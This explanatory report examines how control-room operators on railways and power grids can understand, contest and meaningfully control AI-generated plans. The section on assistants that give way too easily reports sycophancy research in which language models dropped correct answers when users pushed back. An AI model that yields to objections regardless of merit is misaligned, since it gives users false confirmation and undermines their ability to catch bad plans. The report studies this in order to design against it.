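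Operators can also choose a different branch of the decision tree and see what another model predicts. In one use case, an operator thinks that the first model relies on the wrong factors, selects another, and finds that the other train should go first. Switching may be good judgement, but the option also lets operators try models until one gives the answer they want. Schlegel and colleagues mention confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a risk in operators' decisions. Their use cases show how the prototype works, but not whether it helps operators make better decisions.

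Experiments with a British tool suggest that better plans don't always come with better understanding. Charles (2014), in *Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations*, studied how signallers reassign trains to platforms. Interviews and observations suggested that signallers planned and handled disruption more easily with a graphical tool than with a list. Charles then tested three kinds of tool in a laboratory on people with no knowledge of signalling. Participants using an automated electronic tool managed the station more efficiently than those using a list, but the list users understood the task better overall.

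This may be because the list made people work out for themselves how the trains affected each other. Experienced signallers already know much of this, so they might lose less by using the automated tool. A railway might reasonably start trainees on the list.

### Five forms of transparency

Explanations are one way to make a system understandable. Mussi and colleagues describe five forms of transparency, which differ in how much thinking the operator has to do.

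The AI can explain its plan, for example by setting out the delays behind it, or it can help the operator explore the problem herself. She might delay the regional train by only 3 minutes, see that the conflict remains, and then try holding the express. Mussi and colleagues prefer exploration because it lets operators discover the system's limits through experience, whereas they think simple explanations require blind trust.

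In this context, animation means prompting the operator to reflect, perhaps by asking which passengers would be worst affected if the regional train were late. In mirroring, the AI shows the operator patterns in her own behaviour. A dispatcher might learn that she almost never holds an express, or that she amends plans in the morning but accepts nearly all of them at night. Intuitive interface design, the fifth form, makes the situation easier to understand, for example through ecological displays.

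Any of the five might have led the dispatcher to the bus. An explanation would have to include the fact that connections were missing. Exploration would show her the drawbacks of saving the connection, but only once she had thought of saving it. A question about passengers could prompt her to think of it. Mirroring works more slowly, by showing her over many shifts which kinds of problem she tends to miss. It also requires the railway to record individual decisions, and dispatchers may reasonably object if managers can see the results.

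### The cost in attention

The main objection to all these displays is that operators already have too much to look at. Mussi and colleagues share this concern and say AI should reduce the number of screens and tools in control rooms. Schlegel and colleagues report that operators usually consider only the 30 minutes or so after a conflict, because every additional train makes the consequences harder to follow. They therefore recommend minimal displays and do not expect operators to use every view for every decision.

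Too much information could even increase over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may rely on a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. A dispatcher who receives 50 recommendations in a shift would spend about 8 minutes reading explanations if each took 10 seconds, but more than 37 minutes if each took 45. With the longer explanations, she would probably stop reading them, while the railway might still rely on her to do so.

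The experiments with language models support part of the objection. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduces over-reliance, but often takes more time and does not reliably help people tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study of a short display, confidence scores, which brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People still could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

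However, the maze studies show that adding information to a display can reduce work. The highlighted path gave people something more to look at, but it saved them from searching a large maze themselves. The important measure is the total effort of reaching a sound decision, not the number of items on display. A line reading "connections not included" takes a second to read and might save a telephone call or prompt a useful one.

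Even so, dispatchers soon stop noticing a line that appears on every recommendation. It would be better to teach them what the system always leaves out and display a reminder only where one is likely to matter, such as for the last trains of the evening. The two schedules could stay visible, with the detailed reasons one click away.

Few researchers have tested explanations in railway control rooms, so it is uncertain how well this would work there. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analysed 25 studies in depth. Seven dealt with explainability and two with railways, but only one dealt with both. Only three of the 25 involved users in both design and evaluation.

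Some of the studies also measured explainability by asking operators how clear they found the system. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people rated higher-quality explanations as more helpful but made no better decisions with them. A railway that relied on such ratings could therefore choose a display that dispatchers like but that does not help them find flaws in a plan.

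## How operators can challenge and change the plan

A dispatcher who finds a flaw in the system's plan also needs a way to contest it, which means questioning, amending, replacing or refusing the plan with a real chance of changing the outcome. A comment box does not provide this if nobody reads the comments until the trains have passed, and neither does a reject button that needs approval from a supervisor who usually answers too late.

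### Ways to contest a plan

In the two-train example, the dispatcher could contest the plan that makes passengers miss the last bus in six ways.

| Form | What the dispatcher does | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuses the plan | The plan stops, and someone has to find another |
| Asking why | Asks which facts and aims the plan rests on | Nothing yet, but she may learn that the software has no data on connections |
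| Adding a fact | Enters the bus's departure time | The next plan takes the bus into account |
| Changing a constraint or priority | Requires the regional train to be less than 4 minutes late | The software computes a new plan |
| Proposing a rival plan | Asks what happens if the express waits | The software tests her plan and shows the delays |
| Later review | Reports the case after her shift | The railway adds bus data for future evenings |

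Asking why the software chose a plan helps a dispatcher challenge it only if she can act on the answer. Similarly, she can add a missing fact only if the software has an input for it. Software that doesn't model buses can't use a bus's departure time, but it may well accept a latest arrival time for a train, which the dispatcher can set so that passengers catch the bus.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes experimental software that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how the grid is connected or how much power stations generate. Operators can set which kind of action it prioritises.

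Operators sometimes improvise when a system gives them no way to contest its plans. London signallers used reminders to steer Automatic Route Setting (ARS), but reminders are a crude constraint because they rule out a route without indicating a better one. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that users must be able to see what a machine will do next and redirect it fluently. ARS gave signallers little ability to do either.

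### When the operator does nothing

With approval before action, also called management by consent, the system acts only after the operator approves. With a time-limited veto, the system announces its plan and carries it out unless she objects in time. The difference matters most when she does nothing, perhaps because she is on the telephone or has not noticed the plan.

If the two-train plan needs the dispatcher's consent and she doesn't respond in time, it lapses. Both trains then stop at the signals before the single-track section and the delay grows, unless someone sets a route another way. If she can only veto the plan, the express goes first and the passengers miss their bus, even if she would have objected ten seconds later.

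Suppose the software produces 100 plans, 10 of them flawed, and an operator has time to check only half. She catches 4 of the 5 flawed plans in that half, so 6 flawed plans go through, including the 5 she didn't have time to check.

| | Sound plans carried out | Flawed plans carried out | Plans that lapse unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Veto within a time limit | 90 | 6 | 0 |

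Requiring approval prevents 5 flawed plans but also loses 45 sound ones. Let *q* be the share of unread plans that are flawed, *W* the harm of carrying out a flawed plan instead of doing nothing, and *D* the harm of letting a sound plan lapse. Approval is the better arrangement if

*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

With 10 per cent flawed plans, *W* has to be more than nine times *D*. A veto therefore suits situations where inaction quickly blocks the line, and approval suits those where traffic can continue safely and tolerably without a new plan. The calculation assumes that the operator checks equally well under both arrangements, but with a queue of plans awaiting approval, she may be tempted to approve them without reading them.

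If a plan takes effect unless the operator vetoes it, the time limit has to be long enough for her to notice the plan, check it and object. If six plans arrive together with a limit of one minute, and each takes 20 seconds to check, she can check only three. A veto therefore offers the least protection during a major disruption, when many plans arrive at once. It also leaves an ambiguous record, since silence can mean agreement or inattention.

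Some systems go beyond both arrangements. Swissgrid (2026), Switzerland's grid operator, describes turning a decision support tool into an autopilot that selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. Its team put the autopilot into operation between January and May 2025. The project manager recalls a shared goal of maximising the tool's usage rate. Automatic activation raises that rate whether or not engineers would have agreed with each decision.

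### Holding a connection

Suppose the dispatcher's interface offers only "accept" and "reject". If she remembers the bus and rejects the plan, she has to work out by hand that the express must wait 8 minutes, and she may not notice that the delay will make it meet a freight train at the next junction.

The software may also recommend the same plan again on its next run, because its data doesn't include her reason for rejecting it. Even if it excludes that plan, the next one may hold the regional train at a different station for the same 5 minutes.

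Now suppose the dispatcher can click on the regional train, choose "hold this connection" and enter 3 minutes as the longest acceptable delay. The express can no longer go first, so the software holds it for 8 minutes and lets the regional train run on time. The interface shows that holding the connection raises total delay from 5 to 8 minutes. The new plan also deals with the freight train. She can still change her mind, for example if the regional train has only two passengers and the railway could pay for a taxi.

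If the regional train is already 4 minutes late, no plan can satisfy her constraint. The interface should show this clearly so she can phone the bus company instead. The constraint also needs an expiry time, or the software may hold tomorrow's express for a bus that no longer matters.

Speed is the main practical difficulty. In the earlier example the dispatcher had two minutes, including 40 seconds for a telephone call. If recomputing takes the 60 seconds that ADA-PMB's solver may use, she has 20 seconds left to notice the problem, enter the constraint and read the result. The software could avoid this delay by computing in advance the best plan for each order of the trains.

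Other problems may allow much faster recalculation. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration assistant that recommends grid actions in under a second and leaves the choice to the operator. The assistant ran on a test grid, so a real network might need more time.

### The argument for amending plans

The case for letting operators change a plan has three premises and a conclusion:

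1. The software's model leaves out facts that affect which plan is best.
2. Operators know some of those facts.
3. Their knowledge improves the plan only if they can enter it before the decision is due.
4. The system should therefore let operators enter facts and constraints in time, and recompute the plan.

Engineers can add bus data to a scheduling model, but the next problem may involve something else the model lacks, such as a school party or a broken lift. Prenzel and Ringwelski report in *Design of Human-computer Interfaces in Scheduling Applications* that human schedulers tended to find problems in computer-made schedules that better modelling could hardly have prevented. But the same schedulers feared that software would replace them, so some may have looked for reasons to reject its schedules.

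The second premise is true of some operators and some facts. A dispatcher who has worked on a line for twenty years probably knows about the last bus, but a colleague covering a newly merged area may not. Knowledge also goes out of date when the timetable changes.

The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. The dispatcher can reject the plan and use what she knows to make her own. The railway can also ask dispatchers in advance what information the software lacks. But neither helps much with facts that emerge during a complicated disruption, when planning by hand means losing the software's help with all the other trains.

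Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the benefit of good amendments outweighs the harm from bad ones and the time operators spend contesting the plan.

### When overrides improve the result

Operators also override good plans, as operator B did in the earlier example, where accepting everything would have worked better. It is hard to tell from field data on rescheduling how common this is. Court decisions and business forecasts provide better evidence.

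Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have, and the rest did better. The better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking details of a case.

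*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, staff adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse, probably because people make large changes when they know something specific, such as an upcoming promotion, and small ones when they are tinkering.

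These results suggest that an override is most likely to help when it is based on a specific, relevant fact. An interface could encourage this by asking the dispatcher to choose a reason, such as "connection", "crew" or "track condition". Busy staff might pick a reason without much thought, but even an imperfect record would be more useful than a count of rejections.

Another objection is that a sensible local fix can harm the wider network. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight operators during parts of two shifts at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. When an overload appeared that nobody had forecast, a senior operator isolated part of the grid to redirect the current. This relieved the overload but temporarily put the system at greater risk. The operator then had to search through several systems to find the cause.

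The case shows what can go wrong when people improvise a replacement plan, although this operator was not overriding a recommended one. The objection is weaker if the software recomputes the plan after an operator adds a constraint, because it can then show the wider effects within its own model. A change near the edge of one of ADA-PMB's areas could still cause trouble in the next area.

Challenging a plan also takes time, during which the trains keep moving and an overloaded grid remains at risk. The system could reduce the delay by starting with steps shared by the original plan and the likely alternatives. If every plan moves the freight train into a siding, the signal setter can set that route before the disagreement about the express is resolved.

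### What disruption controllers need

A major disruption can last for hours and involve people in several organisations, so operators need to change a plan more than once. Golightly and Dadashi's *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* identifies seven requirements from earlier research on British railways. It deals mainly with controllers, who coordinate the response to incidents, but also covers signallers and dispatchers.

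They compared these requirements with two sets of design principles. Balfe and colleagues based ten principles for transport automation on observations, experiments and interviews. *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011) reports interviews with ten users of British signalling automation, which highlighted how well signallers understood the automation and whether they could predict what it would do.

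The other set comes from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004). The paper starts from what people need to work together: a commitment to a common goal, the ability to predict and direct each other, and shared knowledge that all sides keep up to date. Its ten challenges concern what automation would need to meet these conditions.

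| Requirement in a disruption | Relevant principle from Balfe and colleagues | Related challenge from Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how far the disruption spreads and how long it lasts | Competent, accountable | Make clear when the automation can take part |
| Support people with different roles and priorities | Visible | Take account of other people's intentions |
| Give everyone a shared view | Observable | Make status and intentions obvious |
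| Handle events that differ greatly | Robust, reliable | Negotiate goals |
| Support prediction by people with different experience | Proactive, understandable | Be predictable to each other |
| Change plans as events develop | Directable | Plan collaboratively |
| Be useful outside disruptions too | Protect against loss of skill | Plan collaboratively in all operations |

Operators most need to be able to challenge a plan when events differ greatly and plans have to change. Golightly and Dadashi want controllers to be able to alter a plan repeatedly as new information arrives. A controller might first plan for a two-hour closure, then learn that a repair crew can reopen one track in forty minutes. If she can enter constraints only at the start, she is left with a plan based on the two-hour closure.

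The required shared view does not determine whose changes take priority. One train company may want to protect a connection while another wants its freight train to leave on time. If each can enter a constraint without seeing the other's, the software may find no workable plan. People now often exchange partial plans by telephone, so a shared display could at least reveal the disagreement, although someone would still need the authority to settle it.

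The requirement that tools be useful outside disruptions also applies to the functions for challenging a plan. Dispatchers should use the "hold this connection" function on ordinary evenings, because they may disregard one they see only during emergencies.

Golightly and Dadashi matched the principles to the requirements by analysis and did not test a system built on those principles. Some of the principles are also in tension, since automation is meant to behave similarly across disruptions but also adapt to each one. Their account of ARS still gives a practical reason to take contesting seriously, because some signallers switched the automation off when they could not understand its decisions or had too little time to intervene. Switching it off is a blunt way to reject a decision, and it may be impractical where managers have designed the timetable and workstations around the automation.

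### Entering a wish before the computer plans

An experiment by Prenzel and Ringwelski suggests that people get better schedules when they enter a requirement before the computer plans than when they repair its schedule afterwards. The 35 participants were students with no scheduling experience. They assigned about 25 jobs to four vehicles, trying to keep travel time low and share out the work evenly.

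The participants worked on six tasks, with up to 15 minutes for each attempt. One task was to add an urgent job as early as possible without changing the schedule before 10 o'clock. Another was to ensure that one vehicle finished work at noon. The researchers varied the support participants received.

| Support | Main result |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody solved two of the six tasks in time |
| Colours showing where a job could go | Many participants reached dead ends |
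| Computer plans everything, participant repairs it by hand | Worse schedules than when participants could fix requirements first |
| Participant fixes requirements, computer plans the rest | Among the best schedules |
| Participant chooses groups of jobs for the computer to plan | About equally good |

Repairing a finished schedule is difficult because the computer has fitted the other jobs closely around the one that must move. If the participant fixes that job in place first, the computer can arrange everything else around it. A dispatcher who enters the connection before the solver starts would benefit in the same way.

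Participants with the more flexible tools often ran an optimisation, undid it and tried another. This is a useful way to learn what is possible, but a dispatcher cannot undo a move once the train has entered a single-track section. She would need a simulation mode for trying changes before sending anything to the signal setter.

Similar colours could also save dispatchers time. When a participant began to move a job, the more advanced version used colours to show which positions were available, which required other jobs to change and which were impossible. A dispatching display could likewise show in advance that the express can wait at one station but not at the next.

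The comparison with manual planning overstates the benefit of the computer, because participants had already practised each task by hand before repeating it with automatic support. This order does not explain the difference between setting requirements first and repairing the plan afterwards, since participants did both in the later, automated part. However, the researchers told participants which requirements mattered. The experiment therefore shows how people can enter what they know, but leaves open whether they would remember those requirements without being told.

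### GridOptions in the control room

TenneT's GridOptions decision-support tool offers operators several plans instead of one recommendation. It helps them prevent overloaded lines by changing how substations connect the lines. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version covering part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations.

Operators use the tool in the evening to plan for the following day. It produces varied options in four steps:

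1. It estimates the load on the lines for the permitted substation configurations throughout the day, including what would happen if a component failed.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within safety limits for a long time, and makes sure that several are available at each point in the day.
3. It combines them into strategies for the whole day, using many different weightings of the objectives.
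4. It groups the strategies by the substations they change and keeps a few good ones from each group.

The weightings in the third step matter because the objectives conflict. Suppose leaving the grid unchanged produces a peak load of 108 per cent, while switching twice reduces it to 92. If a percentage point of load has weight *a* and a switching action has weight *b*, switching is better when

16*a* > 2*b*.

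It is therefore better if one switching action counts for less than 8 percentage points of load. GridOptions tries many such weightings, so the operator can choose a trade-off after seeing the results. The grouping in the fourth step keeps the list from filling with small variations on one idea. The process leaves about 20 to 30 strategies for a day.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. But a new set of options every day would have given operators too many unfamiliar strategies to understand. The calculation was also slow. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) notes that this restricts the tool to day-ahead planning.

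The first version in the control room therefore used a fixed shortlist. The developers planned to revise it perhaps once a month, after assessing new strategies with the operators. This lets operators influence which plans they will be offered, at a time when they are not also trying to prevent an overload. However, the shortlist may not include a good plan for an unusual day.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four without help. The average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

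Three operators also rated the tool's usability at 91.7 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done especially well in the first test, so these ratings are weak evidence of how less confident users would find the tool. More importantly, the test showed that operators could navigate the tool, but it included no poor strategies and so couldn't show whether they would detect a bad plan.

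The three operators used the tool exactly as its designers expected. This is a good sign for the layout, but they had little opportunity to do anything else. They could choose a day and open different views of strategies that the tool had already calculated. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators could not yet enter their own actions and compare them with the recommended ones.

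GridOptions therefore helps operators choose a plan better than it helps them challenge one. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose ways to change this. During an outage, the operator could limit the calculation to one region and ask for a result within five minutes. With a few hours available, she could fix the configuration of one substation and ask the software to find the best addition. A day ahead, she could test how a strategy designed for one weather forecast performs under another.

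Fixing one substation and recalculating the rest is similar to what worked for the student schedulers. But Koster and colleagues based their design on observations and scenarios, and have not yet shown in a trial that operators make better decisions with it.

### Using objections to improve the system

An objection can be useful even if it comes too late to change the plan. If dispatchers give a missed connection as the reason for 60 of 200 overrides, the railway has a good case for adding connection data to the tool. Developers can also work with operators before a tool is finished. *A decision support tool for real time rescheduling in dense railway systems* (Gagnon, Altazin and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments with decision makers and regular feedback during the development of a French tool for a real operations centre.

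The railway should not train the software to copy every override. Operator B rejected 12 sound plans and only 5 flawed ones, so software trained on all 17 rejections would mostly learn B's mistakes. Reviewers could replay a sample of overrides in a simulator, compare the software's plan with the dispatcher's, and check the facts behind each objection. Dispatchers should also hear what the reviewers decided, or they may stop objecting.

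### Assistants that give way too easily

A language-model assistant lets a dispatcher challenge a plan in ordinary words. She can type that the regional train should go first because of a connecting bus, without searching for the right menu. But if the assistant accepts every objection, she can't use its agreement to check her reasoning.

Let *o* be the chance that her objection is right, *a* the chance that the assistant agrees with a right objection, and *b* the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. Once it agrees, the chance that she is right is

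*o* × *a* / [*o* × *a* + (1 − *o*) × *b*].

Suppose 60 per cent of an operator's objections are right. If the assistant agrees with 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, an objection it agrees with has about an 82 per cent chance of being right. If it agrees with all of them, the chance stays at 60 per cent, but she may still feel more confident and carry out a bad plan that she would otherwise have checked.

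Researchers often call this tendency to give way sycophancy. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested it by asking three language models mathematical and medical questions and then disputing their answers. The models gave way in 58.2 per cent of cases, moving to a right answer in 43.5 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent.

The 14.7 per cent understates how easily the models abandoned right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which they started with a wrong answer. Objections that included citations were the most likely to make them switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A dispatcher who confidently cites an outdated rule might have the same effect. Newer models have since replaced the versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that were tested, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

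*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that language models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when it came as a reply to their own answer than when the user presented both views together. Detailed reasoning also swayed them, even when its conclusion was wrong. This suggests that a dispatcher who disagrees with a plan could ask the assistant to compare it side by side with an alternative, without indicating which one they prefer.

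An even better arrangement would leave the comparison to the optimiser. The language model would turn "hold the last bus connection" into a constraint and show it to the dispatcher for confirmation. The optimiser would calculate the new plan and its delays from that constraint, so the strength of her wording would not affect the result. The optimiser would still accept a false fact, such as a bus that no longer runs, so the display should show the time and source of any bus data the system has. If she enters a departure from memory, the system could mark it as unconfirmed and let her decide whether there is time to telephone the bus company.

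## What makes the human a real decision-maker

A dispatcher who can reject or amend a plan has the right to decide. She may still decide very little if forty other plans are waiting, if nobody acts on her objections, or if she faces an inquiry whenever she disagrees with the software.

### Six conditions

A real decision seems to need at least six things. Any of them could be missing in the two-train case.

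| Condition | How it could be missing |
|---|---|
| Authority | A supervisor has to approve any change to the plan |
| Time | The express passes the last place it could wait before she has read the plan |
| Information | She cannot find out when the bus leaves |
| Competence | She has never had to judge which of two trains should wait |
| A workable alternative | A freight train occupies the only track where the express could wait |
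| An effect on the outcome | The signal setter has already set the route |

Being present does not make a person a real decision-maker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person who pushes a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but lacks the information or options to influence it. Even someone with real influence may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.

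A person can do fairly well on each condition and still correct few errors. Suppose a dispatcher has time to examine half of the flawed plans, notices the flaw in 80 per cent of those, finds a better plan for 75 per cent of the flaws she notices, and gets it to the signal setter in time in 90 per cent of those cases. She then corrects 27 per cent of the flawed plans (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9). Having time to examine every flawed plan would raise that to 54 per cent, whereas noticing every flaw in the plans she examines would raise it only to 34 per cent. In a real disruption, several of these shares would probably fall together, because a rushed dispatcher also notices less and finds fewer alternatives.

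The conditions give her the opportunity to decide. She may have all six and still click "accept" out of habit.

### Twenty seconds per recommendation

A dispatcher who receives 30 recommendations in ten minutes has an average of 20 seconds for each, but she may still be able to make real decisions if she divides her time unequally. If she accepts 25 routine plans after 8 seconds each, she has 400 seconds left for the other five, or 80 seconds per plan. That may be enough to compare two train orders and consider a connecting bus.

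She is then a real decision-maker for five of the 30 plans and hardly one for the rest. This is sensible if she can tell which five need her attention and the railway does not later treat her as having examined all 30. It fails if each plan expires 20 seconds after it appears, because she cannot use the time saved on an easy plan to check a hard one. The software then effectively decides any plan she cannot check at a glance.

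### The dispatcher who always agrees

A dispatcher who works out every conflict for herself might still agree with the software every time for a month, which would make some regulators suspicious. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews guidance under which a decision counts as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

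Frequent agreement with the software is poor evidence of over-reliance unless the software's error rate is known. If one recommendation in 1,000 is flawed and an operator sees 500 a month, there is a 61 per cent chance that she sees no flawed ones that month (0.999 to the power of 500), and even a perfect checker would then have nothing to override. If one in ten is flawed, the chance of seeing none among just 50 is about 0.5 per cent, so agreement with all 50 would be alarming.

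An operator's decisions are real if she would have chosen differently had the evidence been different. In this sense, she can affect the outcome even if she never changes a plan, because she would have changed a bad one. However, her record would then look exactly like that of a colleague who accepts every plan without reading it.

### A reason for every override

Some employers require staff to justify each override but not each acceptance. This leaves their formal authority intact but makes using it expensive. If the justification costs the dispatcher *J*, and she gives that cost the same weight as the passengers' interests, she will override only when

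*p* > (*L* + *J*) / (*G* + *L*).

As before, *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *G* the gain from correcting a wrong plan and *L* the loss from overriding a right one. If *G* is 9 and *L* is 1, overriding is worthwhile when *p* is above 10 per cent. If the dispatcher must also fill in a form to override, and she counts that effort as a loss of 3, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. If she then sees a 30 per cent chance that a plan will strand passengers, she will let it through, although the passengers would be better off if she stopped it. Fear of blame also raises the threshold if managers investigate failed overrides but excuse failed acceptances.

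The rule can still help where staff override too readily, as operator B did in the earlier example. Green includes written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. A railway that wants reasons could keep *J* small by offering a short menu of them. It could also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances. Both steps would give dispatchers less to gain from agreeing.

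### Priorities set before the shift

In the last case, a supervisor sets the priority weights at 2 p.m., and the software resolves every conflict until 10 p.m. without her deciding any of them individually. In the two-train case, the software sends the express first if the weight for regional trains is 1.5, and the regional train first if it is 1.7.

She may therefore determine what happens to the bus passengers without knowing they exist. If she picks 1.5 because it was yesterday's setting, she has made no real decision about them or anyone else. If the railway replays yesterday's traffic for her with both weights, and she sees which trains lose and by how much, her choice is a real decision about policy. She still has not decided about tonight's bus, unless the software alerts her to unusual cases or she can intervene when someone tells her about that bus.

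### Meaningful human control

The supervisor's case raises the question of whether people can control a system without deciding each of its actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that they can. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people demanded such control without defining it. Their account starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines by setting two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

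The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this test. It gave right answers on the available pictures, but it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, rescheduling software that considers only delays might protect passengers' connection to the last bus for years because giving their regional train priority happened to cause less delay, then strand them on the first evening when it did not.

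A system can also follow people's immediate reasons and miss the purpose behind them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this distinction for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the two-train case, the software follows the instruction to minimise total delay, but the railway gives that instruction so that passengers get where they are going.

The tracing condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the same person must satisfy both parts. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

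The same gap could easily open on a railway. Developers know that the software has no connection data and assume that dispatchers will look out for buses. The dispatchers, who know they are responsible for the traffic, assume that the software has checked the connections. As a result, nobody controls what happens to the passengers, even though everyone involved is competent and well-meaning.

Under this account, the supervisor could have meaningful control if the weights reflect the railway's aims well enough and she understands what they leave out. The railway could also limit the software to easier decisions, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists. It could let the software act alone at noon, when another bus leaves in ten minutes, but not for the last trains of the evening.

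The account doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant, and a system under meaningful control can still serve bad aims. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that researchers had yet to specify the general properties a system needs to meet the two conditions in practice. The six conditions are easier to check in a control room, but they apply to one person and one decision, whereas tracking and tracing also cover the people who chose the objective, the staffing and the deadline.

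### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person nearest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed over control. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on that aircraft. The cockpit controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what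 the other was doing.

Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she argues that the rules left almost nothing else to blame. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can officially have failed.

A rescheduling tool could put a dispatcher in the same position. Suppose she accepts a plan after 20 seconds and it strands a trainload of passengers. The software did what its designers specified, the interface offered a reject button, and the log records that she pressed "accept". An investigator who stops there will call it human error. One who checks the six conditions may find that she had no time to look up the bus and nowhere to hold the express. In that case, the causes lie with whoever set the staffing and designed the tool.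 But if she had time, knew about the bus and could have held the express, the software's recommendation is a weak excuse.

Not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had traced it to the software before the accidents became widely known, so the blame went to the manufacturer. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, so it is better evidence of how a newspaper would treat the dispatcher than of how a court would.

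### Three ways to divide the work

**People decide each case.** The best argument for this is that somebody looks at every plan with knowledge the software lacks. If the dispatcher has heard about the bus, she can act on it tonight, and deciding each case also helps maintain her skill. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) recommend compulsory human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure. The weakness is that a person who has to approve hundreds of plans in a shift will examine some and approve the rest without checking them, and the record will not show which plans were examined.

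**People write the plan and the machine executes it.** *Future train traffic control* (Kauppi et al., 2005), from Uppsala University in Sweden, calls this control by re-planning. The dispatcher keeps an up-to-date plan for all trains, typically on a time-distance graph, and the machine sets the routes to match. If a regional train should go first at a junction, she changes the plan before the trains arrive, so she does not have to override the automation when they get there.

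This arrangement is appealing because she planned the train movements herself and so knows why each train is waiting. The software only carries out her decisions, whereas a dispatcher who approves finished plans leaves the planning to the software. British auto-routes resemble this on a small scale. In the London simulator experiment, workload rose less after a platform closed when signallers used auto-routes than when they used full automatic route setting. That is encouraging, but a test of six signallers using a simpler system is limited evidence for a new way of running a railway.

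Control by re-planning is also limited because the machine will carry out even a bad or outdated plan, and because in a large disruption no person can compare as many train orders as an optimiser can. The optimiser can still help write the plan, as long as the dispatcher sets the main requirements first. Programmers already work with AI in a similar way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers set limits and plan jointly with AI systems before handing over a task, as well as watching the work and reviewing the result.

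**People set rules and audit the outcomes.** The software decides and acts, while people choose its objectives, limit what it may do and review samples afterwards. People have time to consult train companies before setting the rules, and the software applies them equally to every company. That matters to an infrastructure manager such as DB InfraGO, which must not favour one company over another. This may also be the only honest option when decisions come too fast for people to check each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this view of AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, calling for human decisions at defined points, review in batches, and fewer required approvals once a system has proved reliable.

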